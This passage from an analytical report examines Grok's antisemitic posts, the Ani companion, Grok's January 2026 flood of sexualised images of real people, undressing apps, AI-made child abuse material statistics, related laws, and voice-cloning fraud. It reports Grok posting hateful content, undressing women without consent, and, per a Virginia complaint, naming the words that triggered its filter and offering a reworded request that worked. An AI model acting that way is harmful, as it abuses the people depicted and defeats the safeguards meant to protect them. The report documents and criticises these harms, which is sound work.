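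If someone posts a slur in a public thread and tags Grok, a model instructed to match the thread's tone will produce something similar. Its reply then becomes part of the thread, so when the next person tags Grok, the tone it is supposed to match includes its own slur.

The Hill's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy* reports that the company insisted the fault was "independent of the underlying language model". On the same day, Musk wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix Grok's behaviour through its instructions, but "there is too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", according to Maginative. Both explanations may be partly right, because instructions can only bring out text that a model is able to produce. But if Musk was right, deleting the old code would not be enough to fix the problem. The experts PolitiFact consulted also thought the contributing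 factors would probably persist in the next version, Grok 4.

Besides the old code, an instruction that xAI added deliberately also encouraged provocation. Czopek (2025) found that, over the holiday weekend before the posts, xAI had added a line to Grok's published instructions telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect".

### Ani

On 14 July 2025, two days after the apology, xAI introduced animated companions for paying subscribers in the Grok app. The best known, Ani, was an anime-style young woman who acted as the user's girlfriend. The app scored the relationship, and as the score rose, Ani became more sexual and would undress to lingerie. Musk promoted the companions as a new feature. Ani's behaviour was deliberate rather than an unintended result of old code, because xAI's designers had to draw the character, write her part and decide what each level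 unlocked.

Ani was available in the Grok app, not in the public feed, so people had to choose to talk to it. It was more like Character.AI's personas than the Grok that answers posts, though it was part of a general assistant. Months later, Grok's image-editing tool caused a much larger scandal.

### What these cases do to the location claim

How far these cases support the location claim depends on what one counts.

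| Case | Product | Owner | Maker of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of My AI | Bot in a messaging app | Snap | OpenAI |
| Big sis Billie | Persona in a messaging app | Meta | Meta |
| Antisemitic posts | xAI's flagship, answering on X | xAI | xAI |
| Ani | Companion persona in the flagship's own app | xAI | xAI |

My AI and Big sis Billie support the claim that flagship assistants are safer, since neither was a flagship. Grok fits the claim less well. It is a general assistant and xAI's best-known product, so its antisemitic posts were strictly a flagship incident, even though they appeared on a social network. Excluding Grok from the flagships because its safeguards were so poor would make the claim true by definition. Meta's rules also fit the claim less well, because they applied to its general assistant as well as its characters.

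These incidents better support a narrower version of the claim, since they happened outside ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude but at companies with plenty of engineers and money. Meta is one of the largest companies in the world, and Snap, though far smaller, has hundreds of millions of users. The cases also don't support the idea that harms moved there from other chatbots. Snap and Meta introduced My AI and Billie in 2023, before the restrictions on Character.AI, and offered them to people who already used their apps.

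### Safeguards, choices and numbers

Meta's case points most clearly to a product choice. Its safety staff objected, but the rules still allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. More money for safety research would not have changed that decision.

xAI's failure combined a choice of tone with a missing safeguard. In its first statement, on 8 July, the company said that "since being made aware of the content" it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posts, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). If an effective check had already existed, the instructions would have done much less damage. xAI also credited X's users with helping it find problems quickly. Users can do that on a public feed, but relying on them leaves the public to do the testing. Nobody could spot the problem early for Wongbandue, whose daughter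 discovered his messages only after he had come to believe in the relationship.

The number of users matters most for Snap, because even a low error rate produces many bad replies when the audience is large. In April 2023 the company said that only 0.01 per cent of My AI's replies broke its rules. By June, users had sent the chatbot more than 10 billion messages. If each message received one reply and the error rate stayed the same, about a million replies broke the rules. Most of them presumably did no harm, and the rate is Snap's own figure. Snap could have reduced the total, without improving the model, by asking people whether they wanted My AI before adding it to their chats.

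## Grok's image editor and the sexualised pictures of January 2026

On 29 December 2025, X added a feature that let users alter real photographs with Grok, according to The Independent. Within eleven days, Grok had posted more than four million images on X. Many showed women in bikinis or underwear, often because a stranger had asked Grok to undress them.

### A fake in the replies

Dedicated services for making fake nudes from photographs already existed, but users had to find one, upload a picture and share the result themselves. On X, a user only had to reply to a woman's photograph, tag Grok and type a request such as "put her in a bikini", an example that SpaceDaily quotes. Grok then posted the altered picture in the same thread, where the woman and her followers could see it.

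Each public answer also showed other readers that the tool existed and which words worked, whereas an undressing service has to advertise to tell people this.

Grok was already removing women's clothes from pictures in public on X by May 2025, according to a 404 Media report cited in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies behind fake intimate images. That August, xAI added a "spicy mode" for sexual content, according to TechSpot.

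The number of images Grok produced surged after 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in the New York Times analysis *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted 311,762 images from Grok in the nine days before those posts and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, about 14 times as many. Musk's posts can't account for all of the increase, because the editing feature was only two days old when he shared them.

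The targets included actresses, musicians, influencers and ordinary users. "Immediately delete this," one woman wrote on 5 January about a sexualised picture of herself. Indicator reported that Grok added a bikini to an image of the corpse of Renée Good, whom an immigration agent had killed in Minneapolis, and accepted a request to put a Holocaust survivor in a swastika bikini.

### The limits of 8 and 14 January

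Requests peaked on 2 January. Four days later X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images. On 8 January (9 January in British reports), X restricted Grok's image creation to paying users.

On 14 January X went further and said it now blocked everyone from prompting Grok's account for images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. They also reported that the limits did not apply to Grok's separate app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* also said that the app reportedly still undressed real people.

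Ofcom, the British media regulator, gave a different account in an October 2026 update, which said that in January the company had also blocked images of real people in revealing clothes on the standalone service. Geography may explain some of the difference, because xAI said it had blocked such pictures where they were illegal, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued Over Alleged Grok Profits*. The block may also have been in place but failed. In February Reuters found that Grok still sexualised pictures of people even when the prompt stated that they had not consented, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk's SpaceX just got sued over 3 million Grok AI images*.

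### How many images, and of what?

The figure of three million comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit that had a running legal dispute with Musk over earlier research on X. It drew a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced between 29 December and 8 January. Its AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, including 101 that appeared to show children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The Center multiplied these shares by the total number of images, about 4.62 million:

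12,995 / 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million

101 / 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 23,300

Each image in the sample therefore represents 231 images on X. If the sample was random and the labels were right, the total number of sexualised images was probably between about 2.97 and 3.03 million. The range for sexualised images of children is proportionally much wider, from roughly 19,000 to 28,000, because that estimate is based on only 101 images in the sample.

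Labelling errors also affect the count of sexualised children more than the overall share of sexualised images. If a classifier recognised 95 per cent of sexualised images and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the rest, the true share would be 67 per cent instead of 65. But if it wrongly labelled just one image in a thousand as a sexualised child, those mistakes would make up 20 of the 101 images counted. Apparent age is also hard to judge, especially for teenagers.

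The Center counted an image as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in a fluid meant to look sexual. Musk's picture of himself in a bikini and the picture of Renée Good's corpse both meet this definition, so it doesn't distinguish a joke from an assault on someone's dignity.

The Center also did not examine the original photographs, the prompts or whether anyone had consented, as Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* points out. Its estimate therefore counts an adult model who edited her own picture the same as a schoolgirl whose classmate used Grok to undress her in a photograph. The estimate also counts images rather than people, and one person may appear in dozens.

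Later accounts often drop these limits. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an incident entry with an AI-generated summary, calls all three million images non-consensual. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. That is a legal classification, and the sample included images of people in swimwear, so it can't show that every image meets the legal definition.

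The New York Times used a narrower definition and a larger sample. Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January through two AI models, one to find women and the other to judge whether the image was sexual, and then checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41 per cent of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, probably contained sexualised imagery of women.

This is closer to the Center's result than the headlines suggest. The Independent reports that almost two million of the Center's three million images showed women. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) examined more than 20,000 images and found people in minimal attire in 53 per cent. Of those people, 81 per cent appeared to be women, which is about 43 per cent of all the images. The three groups used different samples and methods, so their agreement is good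 evidence that around two-fifths of Grok's output showed women in a sexualised or scantily dressed way. It is not known how many of these women had agreed to it.

On 31 December the detection company Copyleaks found roughly one non-consensual sexualised image a minute in the stream it was watching, according to Indicator. The Center's total is far higher, averaging 190 sexualised images a minute over the whole period. Copyleaks had only a partial view, looked at an early day and applied a stricter test, so its figure doesn't refute the Center's.

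For comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, a large forum for fake sexual videos, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Many of Grok's pictures were milder than pornography, but they appeared in public on one of the world's main social networks.

### Who is to blame, according to Musk and xAI

At the start of January, X warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. Later that month, Musk wrote that he was aware of "literally zero" naked underage images generated by Grok, and that when "adversarial hacking" of prompts produced something unexpected, the company fixed the bug immediately. FOX 5 DC's *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* quotes both remarks from a later complaint.

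Musk's denial covers only nakedness, so it could be true even if all 101 of the Center's images showed a child in underwear. But the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works against child abuse images online, had already reported that its researchers had seen people on a dark-web forum share topless pictures of girls and credit them to Grok (*Dark web users cite Grok as tool for making 'criminal imagery'*, 2026). The attribution came from the forum's users, who may have been wrong or boasting.

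HeadTopics' *Virginia and Oregon sue SpaceX over Grok AI generating sexualized images* reports that in November 2026 X's safety team still blamed people who had worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". Indicator does describe Telegram users exchanging advice on how to get more explicit results. But until X imposed its limits, Grok did what many requests like "put her in a bikini" asked, without users having to circumvent anything.

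Virginia alleges that Grok's published instructions included "assume good intent", according to HeadTopics' *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*. Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents Vergnolle cites. If these accounts are right, xAI relied heavily on users not to misuse the tool.

In July 2026 xAI sued a user for the first time, accusing a South Carolina man of using Grok to generate child sexual abuse material. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, notes that other plaintiffs were by then arguing in court that the company was responsible. Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*, adds that the images allegedly showed adults as well as children. Both sides could be partly right, because a user's crime doesn't relieve a company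 of its duty to build a tool that blocks such requests.

### The official cases at the end of 2026

Malaysia and Indonesia acted fastest, each announcing a temporary ban on Grok in January and restoring access within weeks. Other governments began investigations, most of which were still open at the end of the year.

In Britain, Ofcom opened a case against X in January. It can fine X up to 10 per cent of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). By its October update, Ofcom had collected its evidence and was deciding whether X had met its duties on illegal content, but it had not yet issued a provisional view. The case did not cover standalone Grok, the product that refused users could most easily turn to. Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images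 there because of gaps in how Britain's Online Safety Act covers chatbots.

The European Commission opened its own investigation in January, as Libnanews' *Grok* reports. It is examining how X assessed and limited the risks of adding Grok to its platform. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and limit such risks. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk, and that in one of them X rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". She argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or a related system.

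As of 3 December 2026, the Commission had still not decided. It had fined X €120 million under the same law in December 2025, according to Infokava's *EU accuses Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users*, but that was before the flood of images began. An EU ban on AI tools for making fake nudes took effect in the same week as Vergnolle's article. She doubts that new rules will help if the Commission doesn't enforce existing ones.

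French prosecutors added the images to an inquiry into X that also covers Holocaust denial by Grok. Police searched X's Paris office on 3 February with Europol, the EU's police agency, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026). Musk did not appear for questioning on 20 April. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports that in May the prosecutor handed the inquiry to investigating judges and asked them to place Musk, X's former chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation. This step comes before any decision to hold a trial. Noude's *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (2026) reports that at the end of August Johanna Brousse, head of the prosecutor's cybercrime section, was still calling for formal investigation in a forthcoming book.

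California's attorney general opened an investigation in January, but Virginia and Oregon were the first US states to sue, on 23 November. Both sued under their consumer-protection laws (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). They say that the companies promised safety but removed or left out safeguards that competitors had. Because the claims concern those promises, the states do not have to prove that each picture was illegal. The company replied that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" misused the tool, and that explicit images of real people without their consent had no place on X or in Grok. No court had ruled on the states' claims.

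The Virginia complaint also alleges that xAI sent more than 135,000 reports to the US clearing house for child abuse material between September and December 2025, and that police could not initially use over 90 per cent of them because xAI had left out basic data about users and their locations. According to the complaint, nearly 30 per cent of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still public on X a week or more later.

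The British MP Jess Asato is suing over sexualised images that she says Grok users made of her. The company denies liability and argues that obviously fictitious material cannot breach a person's privacy, according to IBTimes UK. That defence is weakest when the picture looks real, and even a fake that fools nobody can humiliate the person in it. A proposed class action in California alleges that xAI used Grok's abusive outputs to train it further, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. This is much harder for outsiders to check than a picture on X, because it concerns the company's training data.

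### Did people stop or go elsewhere?

Conger and colleagues report that the number of images fell significantly after X limited the tool to subscribers. Some of that fall might have happened anyway, because requests had peaked six days before the restriction and a craze that begins with a celebrity's joke usually fades.

One way to separate these causes is to compare subscribers with other users during the week between the two limits. From 8 to 14 January, subscribers kept the tool and other users lost it. Suppose daily requests that produced an image fell from 100 to 5 among non-subscribers and from 100 to 60 among subscribers. Fading interest alone would have left about 60 among non-subscribers too, so the limit would have prevented 55 of those 60, or 92 per cent. Because these exchanges were public, an outsider with good access to X's data could attempt the calculation.

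Some people may have subscribed to continue, which would spoil the comparison but would itself be displacement, from free to paid use of the same tool. Virginia alleges that X's revenue from in-app purchases on phones rose by 18 per cent in a single day after the change. This is the closest thing to a measurement of displacement in the episode, but it is imprecise because it covers every in-app purchase, and some new subscribers presumably wanted to edit harmless pictures.

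Movement to Grok's app is harder to see, since its pictures don't appear in a public feed. Virginia counted 986,624 downloads by devices in the state between January 2025 and September 2026, but a 21-month total can't show a jump in any single month. Even a monthly breakdown would include people who installed the app after reading about the scandal. xAI could find out by checking whether accounts that lost the tool on X then made similar requests in the app.

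The published estimates don't help either, because they cover the surge and stop before the block of 14 January. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch, into sexual images on the network. He also quotes a post that asked readers whether they had ever wanted to see a neighbour "without clothes", so someone whom Grok had just refused might have found another tool within a few posts.

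The research on crime suggests that most casual users would have given up. Many were joining in a public joke or trying to humiliate someone in front of an audience, which a private app doesn't provide. The people with the strongest motives had more reason to continue, and they could make more extreme pictures in the app without bystanders noticing. Displacement could therefore be malign even if few people moved to the app. According to Indicator, the Internet Watch Foundation found that people had used it to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13.

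Safeguards also improved somewhat beyond the original target. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* reports that, under pressure from Ofcom, the company later stopped people in Britain from viewing or making pornography with standalone Grok's image tool and barred its companion Ani from sexually explicit conversations with them. These changes came from months of further negotiation, so they aren't evidence that the January limits by themselves led to improvements elsewhere.

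The surge in sexualised pictures was mostly new harm. Mr. Deepfakes had closed in 2025, and some of its users may well have tried Grok, but a closure months earlier doesn't explain a fourteenfold increase that began at New Year. X had given a huge audience an easy way to make such pictures, and its owner had publicly demonstrated it.

Users could also stay with Grok and reword their requests instead of switching apps. Shortly before Virginia sued, the state's investigators asked Grok to sexualise ordinary photographs of real people, and it did so with no question about consent. According to the complaint, when Grok refused one request, its reply identified the words that had triggered the filter and included a reworded request that worked.

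## Undressing apps and open-weight models

X could limit Grok's image editor because every request passed through X's servers. Much of the trade in fake nudes relies instead on open-weight image models, which people can run on their own computers or charge others to use through a website.

### What a developer gives up

A company that runs its own image service can prevent harm by refusing requests, checking finished pictures before showing them, closing accounts, reporting crimes, and correcting the model for everyone the next day. It gives up all of these options when it releases the weights. Whoever runs the downloaded model decides whether to use any filter included with it, and even if the licence forbids abuse, the developer rarely learns who is breaking it.

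Developers also cannot take back an app or model once people have downloaded it. In 2019 the maker of an early undressing app withdrew it within days of the first press reports, but copies were already circulating. When a large developer filtered sexual pictures out of the training data for a new image model in 2022, many users kept the old version, which the developer could have switched off if it had been available only as a hosted service.

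People can also alter a released model by training it further on a small set of pictures. They often store the change in a small separate file, which others can add to their own copy of the model. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) describes a dark-web forum that offered 202 altered models in December 2025, some of which reproduced the likeness of identified abuse victims. The foundation can ask a website to remove such a file, but existing copies keep working offline.

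Developers therefore have their best chance to prevent misuse before release. An image model can combine concepts it learned separately, so a model trained on pictures of children and on sexual pictures may be able to depict child sexual abuse. Leaving sexual pictures out of the training data makes this harder, though someone with enough skill and material can restore some of the ability.

### From a released model to an advertisement

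Making fake sexual images with older face-swapping tools required considerable technical expertise, according to *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of people who make such images on the message board 4chan. Diffusion models, which gradually turn random noise into an image, made the task much easier. Commercial websites then removed most of the remaining work. The study cites an audit of 20 paid undressing sites, some of which could also show the person pictured in a sexual position.

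*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* traces the undressing-app business from training data and models to the websites that use them and the companies that provide hosting, advertising, app stores and payments. A site's owner can replace the model without anyone's permission, but would find it harder to operate without a server, a way to charge customers and a way to reach them, so most interventions have targeted these services.

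Indicator reported in July 2025 that Amazon or Cloudflare provided services to 62 of 85 undressing sites, and that 54 used Google's sign-in system. Any of these companies can cut off a site, although its owner may find a less scrupulous supplier. Payment firms can also influence the sites that distribute image models. In May 2025, after pressure from its card processor, a large site for sharing modified image-generation models banned those that depict real people. The ban did not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

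In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, found dozens of apps in both Apple's and Google's app stores that could undress people in images, and the two companies removed some of them. These apps are hard for store reviewers to spot because developers can present them as ordinary photo editors.

In June 2025 Meta sued Joy Timeline HK, a Hong Kong company, to stop it from advertising undressing apps on Facebook and Instagram. Meta said the company had repeatedly evaded its ad checks. Meta earned money from the ads that got through. Blocking such ads may do more good than closing one of the many undressing sites, because ads reach people who weren't looking for such a tool, including teenagers.

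San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 undressing sites in August 2024. He said the sites had received 200 million visits in the first half of that year. By June 2025, his office reported that ten were offline or no longer accessible in California.

It's unclear whether the suit reduced the number of fakes. The 16 sites averaged about 33 million visits a month in early 2024, while Indicator estimated that its 85 sites averaged 18.5 million visitors a month in 2025. These figures don't show whether traffic fell, because one visitor can make several visits and the two lists contain different sites. To test for displacement, someone would have to track traffic to the sued sites, their rivals and any sites that opened afterwards.

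### Counts of AI-made child abuse material

The most consistent figures on AI-made child abuse material come from the Internet Watch Foundation, whose analysts assess reports from the public and also search for material themselves. They found 42 reports with AI-made images realistic enough to pass as photographs in 2023 and 193 in 2024, according to the foundation's *AI-generated child sexual abuse*. Its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives 491 for 2025. A single report can cover a web page with hundreds of images, so the trend depends heavily on whether one counts reports or images.

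| Realistic AI-made material | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 193 | 491 | up 154% |
| Images and videos together | about 7,000 | 8,029 | up 14% |
| Still images | about 7,000 | 4,586 | down about a third |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | up more than 260-fold |

The foundation counted 15,036 images and videos over two years, 8,029 of them in 2025, which leaves about 7,000 for 2024. Nearly all of the 2024 items were stills, so the number of stills fell in 2025 even as headlines reported a surge.

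One possible explanation, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's analysts, is that offenders switched from making stills to making videos. Developers released several open-weight video models in 2025. But the foundation doesn't record whether offenders switch, and it warns that its totals also depend on where its analysts look and what the public reports.

In the first half of 2026 the analysts assessed 6,310 AI-made stills, about 40 per cent more than in all of 2025, according to the Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). The increase in what they found is real, but 2025 was an unusually low year for stills, and the 2026 rate is not quite double that of 2024.

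Better detection could explain part of the rise, but detection is also getting harder. Desmarais (2026) reports that investigators increasingly struggle to distinguish synthetic pictures from photographs. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that the foundation acted on 449,298 abuse images in 2025 and classed only 1 per cent as AI-made. If 1 per cent of the remaining images were also AI-made but mistaken for photographs, the true number of AI-made images would be almost twice the published one. The count also leaves out images that people make and keep on their own computers.

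These figures cover material from every kind of tool, but *Harm without limits* calls open models "the tool of choice" for offenders who make it. On some dark-web forums, members warn each other off hosted services such as Grok because they fear surveillance, and some forums ban people who try to use such services. Better safeguards at the large companies would therefore probably do little to stop these offenders, who had already chosen tools that nobody supervises. The safeguards matter more for casual users, as became clear when Grok's were dropped.

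The Internet Watch Foundation says there is no evidence for the argument that fully synthetic images could replace photographs of real abuse, which criminologists would call benign displacement. It also says that offenders often train models on pictures of real victims. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) argues that the material may instead lower inhibitions, and that the anonymity of locally run models adds to the risk. This is a theory about how people come to offend, and it doesn't measure how many do. But supporters of the substitution argument haven't shown that demand for photographs falls as synthetic images spread, which their argument requires.

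### How many teenagers know a victim

Fake nudes of classmates are more common than the dark-web trade. Thorn, an American child-protection charity, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 and reported in March 2025 that one in eight knew someone who had been targeted. About one in 17 said it had happened to them. An earlier Thorn survey found that about one in ten children aged 9 to 17 knew of classmates or friends who had made such images. The two surveys covered different ages and asked different questions, so their results don't show an increase.

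The number of respondents who know a victim is also a poor measure of the number of victims. If a fake of one girl circulates in a school of 800, hundreds of pupils may truthfully answer yes. The one-in-17 figure is more relevant, but it comes from only about 70 respondents, so a few careless or joking answers would change it noticeably. Greater awareness could raise both figures, since pupils who have had a lesson on deepfakes are more likely to recognise one.

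British children can report sexual images of themselves through a service called Report Remove. In the first half of 2026 it received 420 reports of images that children believed someone had faked or manipulated, compared with 397 in all of 2025. The CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* cautions that AI didn't necessarily produce all of the images. Reports may also have risen because more children had heard of the service.

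The AI Incident Database contains far fewer cases. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, classed 11 of the 109 entries added from February to April 2026 as synthetic sexual abuse or harassment. Atherton's next roundup classed 12 of the 148 entries added in the following three months the same way. Five of these 23 cases involved schools. They include a Texas student who reportedly posted a fake nude of a classmate on Snapchat, students in Tasmania who reportedly made pornographic images of girls at their school, and a former New Orleans teacher accused of making fakes from girls' social media photographs.

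Five school cases in six months must be far below the real number if Thorn's survey is even roughly right, because six per cent of Americans aged 13 to 20 would be about two million people. Atherton warns that clusters in the database partly reflect what the editors researched, so its share of sexual cases isn't reliable evidence of a trend either. For the later batch, for example, he had worked through older reports from Kosovo.

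*Harm without limits* describes how networks on the messaging app Telegram spread thousands of sexual deepfakes in South Korea in 2024, with victims at more than 200 schools, universities and other institutions. More than 80 per cent of those arrested were teenagers. South Korea responded by making it a crime even to possess or view such images.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a US federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including realistic fakes, or to threaten to do so. It does not ban undressing apps, or making a fake of an adult and showing it to nobody. Many of Grok's bikini pictures probably fall outside it too, because the law covers nudity and sexually explicit conduct.

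James Strahler of Ohio, the first person convicted under the Take It Down Act, pleaded guilty in April 2026. He had used dozens of AI platforms and more than 100 web-based models to make over 700 illegal images, according to Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026). He harassed women he knew with fakes of them and their families, and posted images of boys from his community to a website for child abuse material. A court later sentenced him to 15 years in prison, as 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reports.

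Strahler's sentence is weak evidence of the Act's own severity, because Court Watch reports that the indictment also included cyberstalking and child abuse charges, and the maximum penalty for publishing a fake of an adult is two years. His case is better evidence about displacement, because he had more than 100 models available and could easily have replaced any one that refused.

Two other cases in the AI Incident Database involve men in New Jersey and Texas accused of publishing deepfake pornography. The New Jersey case allegedly involves hundreds of albums. These prosecutions depend on finding someone who published the images, which is easier than finding everyone who made them.

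Since 19 May 2026, the Act has also required social networks and similar platforms to let victims request the removal of an image, take it down within 48 hours of a valid request, and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these requirements. They can help a victim even if no one identifies the model or the culprit, but the picture may spread through a school's group chats within those 48 hours. Civil-liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation fear that people will use false requests to remove lawful material, because platforms have a strong incentive to delete material before checking the request.

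No published figures show whether the duty has reduced harm. The number of requests can't show this on its own, because an increase could mean either that there are more victims or that more victims know their rights. Data on how quickly platforms remove images and how often the same images reappear would be more useful.

### Bans in Britain and the European Union

Britain has gone further by targeting the making of images and the tools used to make them. Creating an intimate deepfake of an adult without consent has been a crime there since February 2026. According to the Free Press Journal, the government has also made it illegal to adapt a model to produce child abuse material or to distribute such a model, with a sentence of up to five years. Police can use this law against someone who runs a model offline only if they can find the computer.

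American law is more permissive. *Harm without limits* notes that no federal statute explicitly bans models made to generate child abuse images, and that a US district court found that the Constitution may protect private possession of AI-made material, but not its production. The European Union's ban on AI tools for making fake nudes took effect only in December 2026. A separate directive that would criminalise creating or possessing models designed for child abuse images was still under negotiation in March.

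There is no good measure of what these bans have achieved. The British figures for AI-made stills and children's reports both rose in the first half of 2026, so there was no large, immediate fall in what reached the hotlines. But they are weak evidence of the bans' effect, because the laws were new, the foundation assesses material from around the world, and offenders can keep the models they already have. Regulators have sometimes used other powers. In November 2025, Ofcom fined the operator of an undressing site £50,000 for lacking effective age checks, a breach unrelated to whether the people in the photographs had consented.

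### Role-play on open-weight language models

Open-weight language models also power companions and role-play, as Chai's use of GPT-J showed. In December 2025, OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of models, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz published a study of OpenRouter's traffic. Role-play accounted for just over half of the text that open-weight models processed for OpenRouter's users. OpenRouter attracts developers and enthusiasts, so the share may differ elsewhere, and the study does not cover people who run a model at home.

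The security company UpGuard got a rare look at such conversations in 2025 because badly configured servers were leaking what users typed. In 24 hours it collected about 1,000 messages containing 108 role-play scenarios, five of which involved children. The sample is far too small to estimate how common such role-play is.

The Internet Watch Foundation also found companion websites that offered sexual chats with simulated child characters and could generate illegal images alongside the conversations. Members of the public had reached the sites through advertisements on mainstream social media. The foundation does not say which models the sites used.

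Yet open-weight language models rarely appear in incident records. The two roundups from the AI Incident Database list 20 entries about chatbots and harm to individuals, and at least 12 concern ChatGPT. Others concern Character.AI, Google's Gemini and Tencent's Yuanbao. Yuanbao has offered DeepSeek's open-weight model alongside Tencent's own since 2025, so it may not be clear from an entry about Yuanbao whether an open-weight model was involved. The Belgian man's death after talking to a Chai persona remains the clearest serious case involving an open-weight model.

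The harm may really be rare. Running a model at home takes some skill and a suitable computer, and the people who do it are probably mostly adults. They usually start each conversation themselves, without notifications prompting them to return to a character. Many also write fiction and understand the software well.

Alternatively, these harms may occur without anyone being in a position to report them. If someone becomes suicidal while talking to a model running on their own computer, no company can notice, and the family may not realise that the program was a companion. There is also no obvious company to sue. Fake nudes are different because the victim often sees the picture and complains.

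The lack of reports is weak evidence for either explanation, because we would expect few reports under both. Police and coroners could help by recording which chatbots they find on the computers they examine, including models stored on the machine. Until they do, the lack of reports shouldn't reassure anyone much, but it isn't a reason to assume that many cases have gone unreported.

### The case for open release

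Defenders of open release say that critics should measure how much risk a model adds beyond that of the tools people already have. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on telecommunications policy, took a similar view. It concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights and recommended that the government monitor the risks. Open weights let independent researchers examine a model directly, and let small companies and universities build on work they could not afford to repeat.

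Companion users have reasons to prefer open-weight models. Someone who runs a companion at home doesn't have to worry that a company will sell their conversations. No update can abruptly change the companion's personality, as happened with Replika. This privacy hides harm, but it also protects people who want to discuss something painful without a company keeping a record.

These arguments are stronger for language models than for image models that can produce realistic nudes. In a private role-play, the person who accepts the risk usually bears it. But a girl whose classmate uploads her photograph never accepted the risk and doesn't benefit from the model's openness. The additional-risk test also supports restricting these image models, because making fakes used to take skill and time that most schoolboys didn't have.

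That test comes too late for the image models already in circulation. For new ones, developers could keep the weights open but leave sexual images out of the training data and let outside experts test the model before release. Britain plans to authorise bodies such as the Internet Watch Foundation to do this testing, but companies have no legal duty to submit their models. Open models are several months behind the best hosted systems, according to *Harm without limits*, so the hosted systems give some warning of what people will soon be able to do on their own computers.

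## Cloned voices in fraud and politics

Voice cloning produces new speech in a particular person's voice. Actors and audio editors have legitimate uses for it, but political operatives have used it to mislead voters, and fraudsters have used it to convince parents that their child is in danger.

### From a short clip to a phone call

A developer trains a model on many hours of speech by many people, so that it learns how text corresponds to sound and how voices differ. To clone a voice, the software reduces a sample of it to a list of numbers that describe features such as pitch, timbre and accent. The model then uses those numbers to generate a recording of the voice speaking whatever text the user types.

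A voice-cloning model needs only a short sample because it has already learned how people speak in general. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) reports that the security company McAfee needed only three seconds of audio to make a clone with an 85 per cent match to the original speaker. That figure measures how similar the two voices were, not how many listeners the clone would fool. Three seconds can't show how someone sounds when they panic, so the model fills this in with patterns from other speakers. A phone line hides some of the errors by cutting out high and low frequencies.

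Fraudsters often take the voice sample from social media or from an earlier call they secretly recorded, according to CNN's *AI 'voice cloning' scams are on the rise*. They can play a finished clip, type replies for the software to speak, or have it change their voice as they talk. They can also fake the phone number shown on the victim's screen.

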